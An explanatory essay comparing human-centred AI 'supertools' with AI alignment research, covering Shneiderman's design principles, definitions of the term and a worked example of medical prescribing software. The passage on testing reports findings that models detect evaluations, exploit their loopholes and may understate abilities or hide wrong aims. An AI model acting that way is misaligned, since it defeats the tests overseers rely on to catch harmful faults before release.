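# Are AI supertools inherently safe? Human-centred AI advocates and alignment researchers compared

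## The two traditions and the question between them

Human-centred AI (HCAI) is an approach to designing AI systems that amplify people's abilities and keep people in control. It comes out of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. AI alignment is a separate field that studies how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Researchers in both fields care about safety, but those in human-computer interaction study the user, the screen and the organisation around them, while alignment researchers study how a system learns and what it computes on the way to an answer.

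The best-known advocate of HCAI is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He argues that developers should build AI as powerful tools under human direction, which he calls supertools, and he gives safety as a main reason. In the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman (2021) called it dangerous to start from machine autonomy and counted the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the consequences. Many alignment researchers doubt that building AI as a tool is enough to make it safe. They reply that people act on a tool's output, so a capable tool can still do harm if nobody can trust its internal computation.

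### Where the two fields come from

In *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024) trace the division to the 1950s. One camp, which took shape at a 1956 Dartmouth workshop, set out to create autonomous machines that simulate human intelligence. The other pursued "intelligence augmentation" and saw computers as tools for strengthening human thought. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby suggested in 1956 that people could amplify intellectual power much as they amplify physical power, and in 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined human brains and computers working in very close partnership. The field of human-computer interaction descends mainly from the second camp.

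Its methods come from psychology and fieldwork. Shneiderman recalls that as an assistant professor at Indiana University he teamed up with a psychologist, Richard Mayer, who trained him in experiments on human subjects. He then began to measure how people performed with different programming languages and tools. Later he added usability studies, in which researchers watch people try to complete tasks with a product, and case studies that follow users at their own work for weeks. These methods are good at finding confusion, slips and frustration, but they depend on something going visibly wrong, or at least differently, while a person is using the system.

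Alignment research has a shorter history. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, did some of the early work on "Friendly AI", meaning very capable AI whose goals would remain good for people. Concern about alignment has since spread well beyond such groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from AI companies and government safety institutes, and put better alignment methods among the most urgent needs.

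### A route on a screen and a car on the road

A supertool is an AI-based tool that greatly extends what its user can do while the user directs it. Shneiderman's models for supertools include NASA's Mars rover control rooms and the Bloomberg terminals traders use to follow financial markets. The alignment literature has a similar idea, "tool AI", which computes and displays answers and leaves action to people. According to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, the term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. An autonomous agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

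A route planner on a phone is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one on a map, and the driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. A self-driving car is an agent, even if its route-finding software is identical, because the car also steers, brakes and turns. Both camps have used route planning as an example. Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute, which a forum user reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), took Google Maps as its model of a tool, and Shneiderman lists navigation routes on maps among the displays that give users more control.

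Many designs fall between the planner and the car. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the fourth level the computer suggests one option, much as the planner does. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the tenth it decides everything and ignores the human. Autonomy as alignment researchers understand it begins at about the sixth level, where the computer no longer needs approval. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that on this scale more automation always means less human control, and proposes a two-dimensional framework instead.

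The word "agent" causes some confusion between the camps. A reviewer of Shneiderman's book in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* summarised his contrast as one between software that thinks like a human and powerful automation that improves the user's performance. On that account, agents are a problem partly because they imitate people. For Casper and colleagues, agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act, and so change their surroundings and any software linked to them. These properties are separate, since a share-trading program can act on its own without resembling a person, and a chatbot with a warm manner may only display text. Human-centred writers also care about action, however. Hoque and colleagues exclude autonomous agents from their definition of a human-centred AI tool because such systems lack immediate visual feedback and do not let users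 manipulate things directly on the screen.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

The contrast so far concerns who acts. Alignment researchers also ask how the answer came about, and understanding that question requires knowing how modern AI differs from older software.

In hand-written software, a programmer states the rules, so each rule can be read even if the program contains mistakes. For example, a route planner might give each route one point per minute and half a point per kilometre, then display the route with the lowest total. A route of 20 minutes and 18 kilometres scores 29, and one of 23 minutes and 10 kilometres scores 28, so the planner displays the second. If a user dislikes the result and asks why, the programmer can point to the half-point per kilometre and defend or change it.

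Developers of a trained model instead set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and supply examples of the behaviour they want. A training procedure compares the model's outputs with the examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch, repeating this many times until it produces a rule that nobody wrote. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies a method of this family to route planning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses a record of the routes people took to infer the preferences that would explain their choices, then recommends new routes accordingly. The paper reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality at a global scale. Developers use learned behaviour mainly because it is often better than anything a programmer would have thought to write.

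A planner with learned preferences looks the same to the driver as one with written rules. It is still a tool that displays a route and leaves the driving to the user, but nobody chose its preferences directly. An engineer could look at the learned numbers in a model with only two parameters and make sense of them. The large language models behind current chatbots have billions of unlabelled parameters.

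This is a problem for testing, because different learned rules can produce the same behaviour on every example the developers check. If drivers in the recorded trips avoided a certain road because of long-running roadworks, a model could learn to avoid roadworks or to avoid that road. Both rules match the recorded trips, and both pass a test on other trips from the same months. They produce different routes only when the works end and a model that learned to avoid the road continues to send people the long way round. Alignment researchers would say that this model was "aiming at" the wrong thing. The phrase refers to whatever the computation selects for, in untested cases as well as tested ones, and need not imply wishes or consciousness.

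Shneiderman knows that learned systems can fail in this way. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008 and tried to predict influenza outbreaks from patterns in people's Google searches. It worked for a while. Then people began to search differently, Google revised its search algorithms, and the predictions became so poor that the company closed the site. The early success had shown that certain searches rose and fell with influenza, but not that they would continue to do so. Shneiderman concludes that machine learning repeats the past, including its mistakes, and that people must therefore stay in charge, with activity logs and independent investigators to learn from each failure. This is sensible advice for failures that somebody eventually notices, as happened with Flu Trends because the real number of influenza cases became known later.

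Alignment researchers worry most about errors that no one notices in time, and recent systems have given them another reason to worry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Casper and colleagues accordingly ask for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its abilities or conceal that its aims are wrong. In the roadworks example, testing in more months and cities would eventually have exposed the error. More tests help less if the system behaves differently whenever it detects one.

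This is why alignment researchers speak of a model's internals. A system has trustworthy internals if the process that produces its outputs aims at what its users want, rather than only at looking right when somebody checks. Two models can give the same answers throughout testing even though only one of them has this property. This is true whether the system acts by itself or only displays its answers, since developers can use the same trained model to display answers or to steer a car.

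### What "safe" might mean

Most of these writers were arguing against other opponents, not each other. Shneiderman debated software agents with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), and Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) criticised colleagues who picture advanced AI as a single rational agent. Partly for this reason, the claim that supertools are safe has never had one agreed meaning. It has at least three, some much stronger than others.

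On the strongest reading of the claim that supertools are inherently safe, a system is safe because it is a tool, whatever it computes inside. One clear case of a tool whose advice led to serious harm would refute this, and it is hard to find anyone who defends it without qualification. Karnofsky comes close when he writes that with a tool "there is no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation". Yet he accepts that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first. His confidence also rests on the premise that the program has no overall goal of its own, which is a claim about internals. A programmer can confirm that premise for hand-written software by reading the code, but someone has to investigate whether it holds for a trained model.

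On a more modest reading, a tool is safer than an agent of equal capability, which leaves open whether either is safe enough to use. Karnofsky also makes this claim, writing that artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks) would be "far more safe" in tool mode than in agent mode. So does Shneiderman (2022) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about his book, where he expects the human-centred approach to lead to a "safer" future. The comparison is plausible for many tasks, because a person who must approve each step has a chance to stop a bad one, but it does not hold for all tasks. An airbag that waited for the driver's approval would be useless, and Shneiderman himself assigns airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers to computer control because there is no time for a human to intervene.

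Shneiderman's most careful statement fits a third reading, that a tool is safe under certain conditions. In the 2020 paper he argues that systems become reliable through sound technical practices, safe through open management that builds a culture of safety, and trustworthy through independent oversight. "Safe" in this sense describes an organisation at least as much as a piece of software. By this standard, a hospital or an airline could buy an excellent supertool and still operate it unsafely. To assess the claim, one has to know which conditions are necessary, how often organisations meet them, and whether those conditions would catch the hidden errors that alignment researchers have in mind.

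A medical example shows that one can accept one of these readings and reject another. Imagine software that reads a patient's record and recommends a drug and a dose. It cannot order or administer anything, and a doctor signs every prescription. The developers trained it on hospital records that left out the frailest patients, who were treated in a separate unit with separate files, so the model never learned that such patients need less of a certain drug. For a frail patient, it recommends the usual dose. The number looks normal, the doctor signs, and the patient is badly hurt, even though the software itself took no action.

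A doctor who hears of this case should stop assuming that the adviser is safe just because it only gives advice. She can still reasonably believe that it is safer than an automatic pump that runs on the same model and delivers the dose directly. Shneiderman observes that with medical, financial and legal advice, an alert person may have time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or investigate further. The pump allows no time for this, but the adviser's advantage shrinks if the doctor has forty prescriptions to sign before lunch and stops reading them.

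Her view of the third reading will depend on what she thinks the hospital's precautions can detect. If the hospital records every recommendation, reviews its near misses and lets outside auditors compare outcomes across patient groups, someone may notice that frail patients do badly on this drug, perhaps after several have been harmed. She might call the adviser safe under those conditions. A colleague could still doubt the audits, because auditors see only recommendations and results, and a model with a rarer fault, or one that behaves differently when examined, could pass every review. The two doctors agree that the adviser is a tool and that a tool is better than the pump, but they disagree about whether outside checks can replace knowledge of what the model computes.

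## What scholars, university institutes and companies mean by human-centred AI

Whether the prescribing software counts as a success for HCAI depends on what HCAI is meant to achieve. Shneiderman promises safety when people direct the tool and organisations check it. Others who use the term promise fairness, ease of use or public benefit, and some of them build autonomous machines. According to the reference site Encyclopedia.pub, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called their work on self-driving technology "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence". Evidence about supertools may therefore not apply to other projects with the same label.

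### Reviews of the literature

The phrase "human-centred AI" spread quickly. In HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), Shneiderman reports that it had 12 citations on Google Scholar in 2017, 283 in 2020 and 1,524 in 2022. *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023) found that about two in three of the 109 papers it reviewed did not define the term. The researchers had searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in July 2022 for "human-centred AI" and its longer and American forms. They found 215 sources and excluded purely technical studies and those in which AI was incidental.

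The definitions that Schmager and colleagues found are better evidence of confusion than this count alone, because a researcher can use a term consistently without defining it. The definitions differ in substance. Shneiderman's, the most widely used, is about enhancing human performance in ways that make systems reliable, safe and trustworthy. Mark Riedl asks designers to treat an AI system as part of a larger system that includes users, operators, clients and people nearby. A European Commission expert group wants AI committed to "the service of humanity and the common good". An automatic flood barrier could meet the Commission group's standard but not Shneiderman's, if it doesn't enhance anyone's performance.

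The definitions conflict over whether AI should resemble people. The 2019 definition by Wei Xu, of HCAI Labs in California, includes technology that becomes "more like human intelligence", and Stanford University's institute wants AI to be inspired by human beings. But Shneiderman thinks that imitating people misleads designers.

In 2023, Capel and Margot Brereton published a critical review of research that explicitly uses the terms "human-centered artificial intelligence" or "human-centered machine learning", or variations on them. They found considerable ambiguity about how to frame, design and evaluate HCAI, and identified interaction with AI and ethical AI as emerging areas. They also proposed a new definition, as Schmager and colleagues did that year.

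In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest looks beyond research papers and finds four themes in how university courses, companies and regulators describe human-centred AI: supporting human skills without displacing them, building in values such as transparency, using human behaviour as a benchmark, and studying AI systems with the methods of psychology. Only the first resembles the case for supertools. For example, a laboratory that tests whether a model reads X-rays as well as a radiologist is working on the third theme, even if the hospital plans to replace the radiologist.

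### Control for the user

Of the leading definitions of human-centred AI, Shneiderman's includes the most direct claim about the safety of tools. He wants designers to combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control, and he prefers supertools to AI "teammates". He also accepts some autonomy, approving of "active appliances", such as washing machines and lifts, that run themselves within narrow limits. In 2023 he wrote for HCI International that he had come to think it more realistic to seek safer systems than to promise fully safe ones.

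He shares the common belief in explainability, but leans towards interfaces that guide the user through a decision step by step, or towards interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. He praises the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for arguing that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. If the prescribing software worked from a short list of readable rules, a doctor might notice that none of them mentioned frailty. That would largely answer the alignment researchers' objection in this case.

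It would not help with a large language model, which nobody can read in this way. Yet Shneiderman counts ChatGPT as an impressive supertool, though one that needs guardrails, oversight and regulation to prevent fabrications and abusive language. He also sided with those who wanted to pause its dissemination while development continued. His category therefore includes systems whose inner workings are opaque, and he relies on protections around the model to make them safe.

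Researchers outside computing have also adopted this meaning. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), a paper on the specialists who manage technical vocabulary, describes AI as a tool under human control. It recommends keeping AI "in the loop" instead of the usual advice to keep a human in the loop.

### Design around human needs

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, treats HCAI mainly as a way of organising development around a triangle of technology, human factors (the study of people's abilities and limits in working with machines) and ethics. A team that neglects ethics risks harming people, one that neglects human factors will struggle to get its product adopted, and one that neglects technology may produce nothing new. He wants specialists in all three to work together from the first design to monitoring after release.

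Xu is more welcoming to agents than Shneiderman. He describes modern AI as "tool + collaborator", able to start actions as well as respond to commands, and says people and AI might share tasks such as driving and mission planning. He agrees that the worry about "teaming" weakening human control is valid, and would require people to keep the leading role and final authority. Shneiderman had a similar exchange with the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who agreed that present AI lacks the qualities of a teammate but asked whether future AI could have them, and whether anyone should want it to.

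Final authority is a looser condition than approval of each step. A hospital could let a pump act as an autonomous agent, changing doses by itself all night, and still claim that a nurse has final authority because the nurse can stop it.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) does not treat an AI system as safe just because it is a tool. It lists "safety and robustness" separately from "human control and empowerment" among its eight guiding principles. Under the safety principle, Xu asks for systems that behave predictably in uncertain conditions, detect anomalies, and have alerts and emergency shutdowns. These requirements apply to any AI system, whether it advises or acts.

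Xu also recognises that trained models can be opaque and can perform badly on cases unlike their training data, as happened with the frail patients. To address opacity, he mostly proposes better explanations for users. Interfaces would show the system's reasoning in pictures or ordinary language to help users judge its outputs. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output.

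In *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) try to make HCAI precise. They define an explanation as a representation of the reason for a decision, which the recipient should find understandable and acceptable. They note that an explanation can be independent of how the system reached its decision, especially when a neural network made it. Prescribing software, for example, could give a doctor a clear and medically acceptable reason for the usual dose, even though that reason played no part in the calculation.

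Serafini and colleagues include agents in their definition of HCAI. Their "HCAI agent" has goals, observes its surroundings and acts on them, but must never be fully autonomous, so that people can always step in. They also count displaying data on a screen as an action, because it changes what a person knows. By that standard, a phone's route planner acts even though it doesn't steer the car. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tools are safe because they don't act, and it brings Serafini and colleagues close to the alignment researchers, who worry about what people do with a tool's output.

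### Benefit to communities and society

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, which opened in 2019, uses the phrase even more broadly. Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, quote the institute's mission as advancing research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition". James Landay, a co-director, set out three principles in a lecture to Stanford students: AI should be guided by its impact on society, take inspiration from human intelligence, and augment people rather than replace them (Landay, 2025, *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough*).

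Landay distinguishes three groups that designers might put at the centre. With a self-driving car, a user-centred team thinks about the driver. A community-centred team adds pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. A society-centred team considers the whole city or region, and may ask whether it would be wiser to build better public transport. That question would also apply to a conventional car with an excellent AI route planner, so it doesn't depend on whether the car is a tool or an agent.

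This approach has an advantage over one focused only on the user, because a tool can serve its user well at other people's expense. A landlord might have complete control over software that finds the highest rent each tenant will pay. Shneiderman also cares about social effects, but a clearer interface for the landlord would not help the tenants.

Human-centred AI does not rule out autonomous agents either. Landay's slides present agentic AI as the next step in generative AI and recommend "Human + Agent Collaboration" in radiology. One of his examples shows that consulting users can lead towards autonomy. In design sessions about home health technology, older adults proposed a red button that would "stop everything", a clear demand for human control. They also imagined a doorway device that would detect how much money a carer was taking out of the home and stop a thief from leaving. This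 device would have to identify a theft and act without anyone's approval, and a false alarm could trap an innocent carer.

Landay discusses biased sentencing, manipulation on social networks and privacy, but not how to check what a model computes. This was one lecture in a design course, so it is weak evidence about the institute's research as a whole. But it shows that a leading advocate can explain HCAI at length without making any safety claims about tools or mentioning whether a model's internal workings can be trusted.

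### Company guidelines and branding

IBM's wording is the closest to Shneiderman's. IBM researchers, quoted by Guest, describe HCAI as an emerging discipline that aims to amplify human abilities rather than displace them, and to preserve human control. They also include transparent operation, equitable outcomes and respect for privacy. Google's design group took a narrower view in 2018. According to Encyclopedia.pub, it presented human-centred machine learning as the user experience of AI. It advised starting from human needs and addressing them in ways that only machine learning makes possible. In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) describes a 2023 article by Microsoft's Mihaela Vorvoreanu as stressing AI's effect on society, users' agency and responsible development.

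None of these statements, as reported, forbids autonomous agents. A company could sell an agent that books travel and pays invoices, give the customer a cancel button, and still claim to preserve human control. IBM's definition includes "transparent operation" but no test for it, so a vendor could meet it by telling customers what data the system uses, without anyone having examined the model's computation.

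This vagueness raises the suspicion that the phrase is mainly meant to reassure. *Problematizing "Empowerment" in HCAI* (2023) argues that the language of HCAI is used to calm fears about machines by pointing to human benefits, while ignoring people's freedom to refuse AI. The criticism is fair where the wording promises empowerment but never mentions the option of not using AI. It cannot show that the companies are insincere, because that would require knowing whether the guidelines ever led a company to delay, change or cancel a product.

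### What practitioners rate as important

Aung Pyae, a researcher based in Thailand, tried to settle what "human-centred AI" means by asking people who work with AI. He collected 81 definitions from academic papers, international organisations, company websites and educational videos, and extracted 78 attributes of "human-centredness". He put the 15 that appeared in more than half of the definitions straight onto his list. A panel of 15 experts rated the other 63, and after further consultation he added 11 of them, for a total of 26. In a survey sent out by email, social media and messaging services, 120 people then rated each of the 26 from 1 to 7.

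"Human values" came first, with an average of 5.91, followed by "human benefits" at 5.75. "Human control", which is central to Shneiderman's meaning, came thirteenth at 5.38. Respondents also disagreed about it more (standard deviation 1.45) than about any other item except "human emotions", which came last at 4.82. Pyae suggests that practitioners differ over how much human oversight is best.

Pyae sorts the attributes into four tiers, from ethical foundations down to personalisation and emotion, but the boundaries between tiers deserve little weight. With 120 widely spread answers, the average for human control is uncertain by about plus or minus a quarter of a point. "Human well-being" scored 5.34 and fell into the tier below human control. The gap between human values and human control is more convincing, although volunteers recruited online may not represent the profession, and Pyae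 notes that end users and policymakers were underrepresented.

The list of attributes may matter more than their ranking. It includes trust, dignity, empathy and ease of use, but safety appears only within the definitions of other attributes, such as human needs. No attribute concerns what a model computes. Because Pyae drew the attributes from existing definitions, the survey could hardly show whether practitioners care about a model's internals. It does suggest that people who write definitions of HCAI seldom make internals a central concern.

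### Whether the term is too broad to guide design

Guest makes the most radical version of the charge, arguing that all AI is human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human mental work, a definition that covers the abacus and the alarm clock as well as the chatbot. Since people are always involved, often as hidden workers, the label does not distinguish one kind of AI from another. She cares instead about whether the technology enhances, replaces or displaces human thought, which can depend on who is using it. A calculator saves time for an adult who can add, but it can stop a child from learning how.

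Her example counts against any simple rule that tools are good for their users, but it is less damaging to HCAI as a design aim. Shneiderman and Xu ask for AI that enhances people's abilities, which is one of Guest's own three relationships. "Human-centred" can be a reasonable name for that goal even if it is useless as a name for a type of machine.

Schmager and colleagues find two ideas shared across the varied accounts of human-centred AI. These are augmentation, meaning that AI should strengthen people's abilities rather than replace them, and control, meaning that people should govern what AI does. Engineers can turn such ideas into specific requirements. Serafini and colleagues, for instance, derive from the principle of human autonomy a requirement that developers can build and test: an agent's inputs must include some signal that a person wants to interrupt it.

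The shared ideas of HCAI give a hospital a reason to prefer the prescribing adviser to the automatic pump, because the adviser leaves the decision to the doctor. They are much less help in choosing between two advisers with the same screen and the same test results, one of which has learned a bad rule about frail patients. Both appear to augment the doctor, and she can refuse the advice of either. To choose between them, the hospital needs evidence about the models, and the shared ideas do not specify what evidence to look for.

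Generative AI has since challenged the human-centred method itself. Yvonne Rogers, whose definition of HCAI includes enhancing people rather than replacing them, moderated a panel on this at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in April 2026. Rogers and colleagues write in their panel proposal that keeping people in control had been paramount to HCAI, but that "everything changed" when generative AI arrived in late 2022. AI can now do much of the research that was supposed to keep designers in touch with people. It can write interview questions, analyse the answers and even take the place of users, and some companies sell studies with simulated participants.

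Researchers disagree about using generative AI to interpret interviews. More than 400 signed an open letter against using it for reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers interpret interviews partly by reflecting on their own role. Susanne Friese replied that nobody rejects highlighters for being unable to interpret a text, and that researchers could use AI to support their own work. Her reply is persuasive when a researcher still reads the interviews, but it does not cover a study with no interviews. If a language model stood in for the doctors in a trial of the prescribing software, it might have the same gaps in its knowledge of frail patients as the software, and no real doctor would have the chance to object.

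## Shneiderman's design case for supertools

Shneiderman's argument for supertools starts from a dispute about how engineers describe automation. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels place every system on a single scale. At the first level the person does everything without the computer's help. At the second the computer lists all the options, and at the third it narrows them to a few. Levels four to six range from suggesting a single option, as a route planner does, to acting unless the person vetoes it. From the seventh level up, the computer acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports. At the seventh it always reports what it did, at the eighth only when asked, and at the ninth only if it decides to. At the tenth it ignores the person.

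Shneiderman calls this list "mind-limiting" because it forces a trade-off between automation and control, and admits that he once repeated the idea in his own textbook. In *Human-Centered AI*, the slides for a 2021 talk, Shneiderman (2021) contrasts the textbook's 1986 edition, where he wrote of "balancing" automation and human control, with the 2016 edition, where he wrote of ensuring human control while increasing automation. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, for the National Academy of Engineering, Shneiderman (2022) gives two everyday counterexamples. A programmable thermostat gives a homeowner better control of the temperature, and cruise control helps a driver manage her speed.

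These examples refute the idea that automation always reduces the user's control. They are weaker evidence against the ten levels. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues divided work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a system can be highly automated at one stage and manual at another. Likewise, a phone camera can automate most of the focusing and leave the choice of subject entirely to the photographer. For focusing alone, more automation still means less control, since she gives up the choice of focus until she taps the screen to take it back. Shneiderman comes close to this view in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), where he recommends high automation "for some tasks" and high human control for others. His objection is stronger when applied to the person's larger aim. A driver who hands the throttle to cruise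 control gets a steadier speed, which is what she wanted to control.

### Four quadrants and two danger zones

Shneiderman replaces the single scale from human control to computer automation with two axes, one for each, so a design can be high on both. He wants designs for complex and poorly understood tasks to be high on both. His examples of this combination are the lift and the phone camera. A lift passenger chooses a floor, while the software coordinates several lifts and opens the doors only when one has arrived. Firefighters can override the software.

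At the lower right, automation is high and human control is low. This quadrant holds fast-acting devices such as airbags and pacemakers, and well-understood jobs such as changing gear. The upper left holds activities that people want to master for themselves, such as playing the piano or riding a bicycle. The lower left, where both automation and control are low, holds clocks, mousetraps and landmines. A device with hardly any automation can still be deadly if nobody controls it, as with a landmine once it is in the ground.

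Shneiderman compares the quadrants on a single problem, pain relief in hospital:

| Design | Automation | Human control | How the dose is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine drip bag | Low | Low | The bag delivers a fixed amount regularly |
| Automatic dispenser | High | Low | The machine uses the time of day, activity and body sensors |
| Patient-guided dispenser | Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, within limits |
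| Patient-guided, clinician-monitored system | High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger and machine learning chooses the amount |

The automatic dispenser's sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels, so there is good reason to give the patient a trigger. But a patient with a trigger could overdose, so the patient-guided dispenser typically locks for six to ten minutes between doses and caps the total over one to four hours. In the design Shneiderman prefers, staff in a control centre also monitor hundreds of pumps. The patient decides when to ask for relief but does not control how the model converts a request into a dose.

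Shneiderman marks two danger zones at the edges of his diagram, excessive automation and excessive human control. He puts the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the first zone. He also criticises Tesla for the name "Autopilot", which may encourage drivers to pay less attention. Excessive human control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes. His remedies make people safer by taking control away from them. They include ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol, and jet engines that allow reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. He leaves harder cases open, such as whether a car should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour over the limit when the driver may be a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

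Neither axis has a scale, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Without them, experts can describe the same machine differently. Shneiderman cites surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control. Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, reviewed his book in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) and described work with the da Vinci surgical robot as suited to high human control and low automation. The diagram also sets no threshold for "excessive" automation, so investigators may agree after a crash that there was too much, but a designer can't use the diagram to check beforehand.

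### Four pairs of metaphors

In his 2022 book, Shneiderman also tries to change what designers picture when they start work. He sets out four pairs of metaphors and, as HFES notes, prefers one metaphor in each pair.

Shneiderman prefers supertools to intelligent agents. A music service built as a supertool would give listeners sliders to adjust its recommendations, whereas an agent would try to work out their tastes itself. He also prefers tele-bots, machines that a person operates from a distance, to robot teammates. He counts the da Vinci surgical robot as a tele-bot, and his slides quote its maker's statement that "Robots don't perform surgery." Taylor objects that some jobs need robots with bodies, but her example is also the da Vinci, so she and Shneiderman may disagree less than she thinks.

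His third pair contrasts assured autonomy with the control centre. Engineers who seek assured autonomy try to show in advance that a machine will behave properly by itself. In a control centre, people watch displays of what the machines are doing and what will happen next, and they can use a log to investigate afterwards. Finally, he prefers active appliances to social robots. A cash machine, for example, does part of a bank clerk's job without looking like a clerk.

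Several of these preferred designs act without anyone approving each step. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves while controllers on Earth choose where to explore, and Shneiderman's slides list the implanted pacemaker as an active appliance. His favoured designs therefore include more than tool AI, which leaves all action to people. He is less concerned with whether machines act on their own than with ensuring that they don't imitate people and that somebody is responsible for them.

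Shneiderman's contrast between assured autonomy and control centres is the most relevant of his pairs to the dispute with alignment researchers, who also want grounds for trusting a system before anyone relies on it. A control centre is a poor substitute for those grounds if its displays don't show the fault. But a hospital could have both a control centre and grounds for trust, and Shneiderman asks for "great care and constant review" where machines must act too fast for people to supervise.

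### Visible objects, previews and reversible actions

The interface principles behind supertools are older than the current debate. In the 1990s Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, argued for screens on which people act on visible objects instead of typing commands. Someone who drags a file to the bin sees it go and can take it out again. In 2020 he listed six "Prometheus Principles", named after the Greek god who gave people fire:

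- consistent interfaces, so that users can form, express and revise what they intend
- a continuous display of the objects and actions that matter
- actions that are rapid, incremental and reversible
- informative feedback on every action
- progress indicators
- reports that confirm completion

He also recommends previews. A phone camera shows the picture before the photographer presses the button, so she can move, zoom or change the focus. His slides contrast a report that explains a mortgage decision afterwards with a "prospective" interface, which might let an applicant change the loan or the deposit and see how the likely decision changes before applying.

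Some evidence suggests that these principles help. Shneiderman reports that people found information faster with the sliders in his group's HomeFinder and FilmFinder programs than with natural-language queries, and that comprehension and satisfaction were high. However, the HomeFinder study dates from 1992, long before language models could hold a conversation, and faster searching does not show that a tool is safe.

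One of Shneiderman's recommendations is in tension with what alignment researchers want. He writes that interfaces "should mask the underlying computational complexity", as a car's ignition lets a driver start the engine without thinking about the algorithms that control it. This is good advice for cars, because engineers understand those algorithms and can repair them. But a large language model's interface can hide a computation that even its developers don't understand.

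### Turning a free-text adviser into a supertool

Shneiderman gives examples of supertools but no method for building them, and Hoque and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear one. Still, Shneiderman's principles are specific enough to apply to an imaginary case. Suppose the hospital's prescribing software is a chatbot. A doctor types, "Woman of 81, 52 kg, broken hip, what dose?" and the software replies with a confidently worded paragraph recommending 10 milligrams twice a day. The doctor copies the dose into the hospital's ordering system.

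The designers start by making the relevant objects visible. Next to the answer, the screen now shows labelled boxes for the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. If the software has read 52 kilograms as 25, the doctor can correct it. If the box for kidney function is empty, she can see that nobody supplied a value. This prevents misread questions and hidden gaps, provided that the software calculates the dose from the boxes. If it still works from the original sentence, correcting a box may change nothing. Even accurate boxes show only what went into the calculation, not how the model weighs one fact against another.

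They then add a preview that shows the doctor three possible doses instead of one, each with a curve of the expected drug level in the patient's blood over the next day. When she moves a slider for kidney function, the curves change. If the recommended dose rises as the kidneys get worse, she will suspect a fault. However, the camera's screen shows light from the actual scene, while the blood curve is the model's prediction. If the model is wrong about frail patients, the dose and the reassuring curve can both be wrong.

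A slider for frailty might expose the error, because the dose would not change when the doctor moved the slider. But the designers would have to think to include it, and the doctor would have to try it and know that the dose should fall.

Next, the designers let the doctor send the dose straight from the screen, which prevents copying mistakes, and cancel the order until a nurse gives the drug. A range check blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, such as an invented figure of 100 milligrams, but it still allows the usual dose, which is dangerous for a frail patient. Cancelling the order also doesn't help once the patient has swallowed the dose.

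The principle that actions should be incremental offers more protection. The software could propose half the usual dose, followed by a blood test before any increase. The test would give the doctor information from the patient's body instead of from the model, and might reveal the error before it causes serious harm. This works only if the first dose is tolerable, the test measures the right thing and the patient can wait for full treatment.

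Feedback comes last. The screen confirms when the nurse gave the drug and reminds the doctor about the test, which prevents forgotten orders and missed follow-up. A log records the model's recommendation and the doctor's decision for later review.

The finished tool is much better than the chatbot, but it answers a narrower range of questions. A doctor could ask the chatbot about an unusual combination of drugs that no designer had provided for. If the hospital keeps a free-text box for such questions, the tool will again fail in the ways the chatbot did.

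### How much Shneiderman claims

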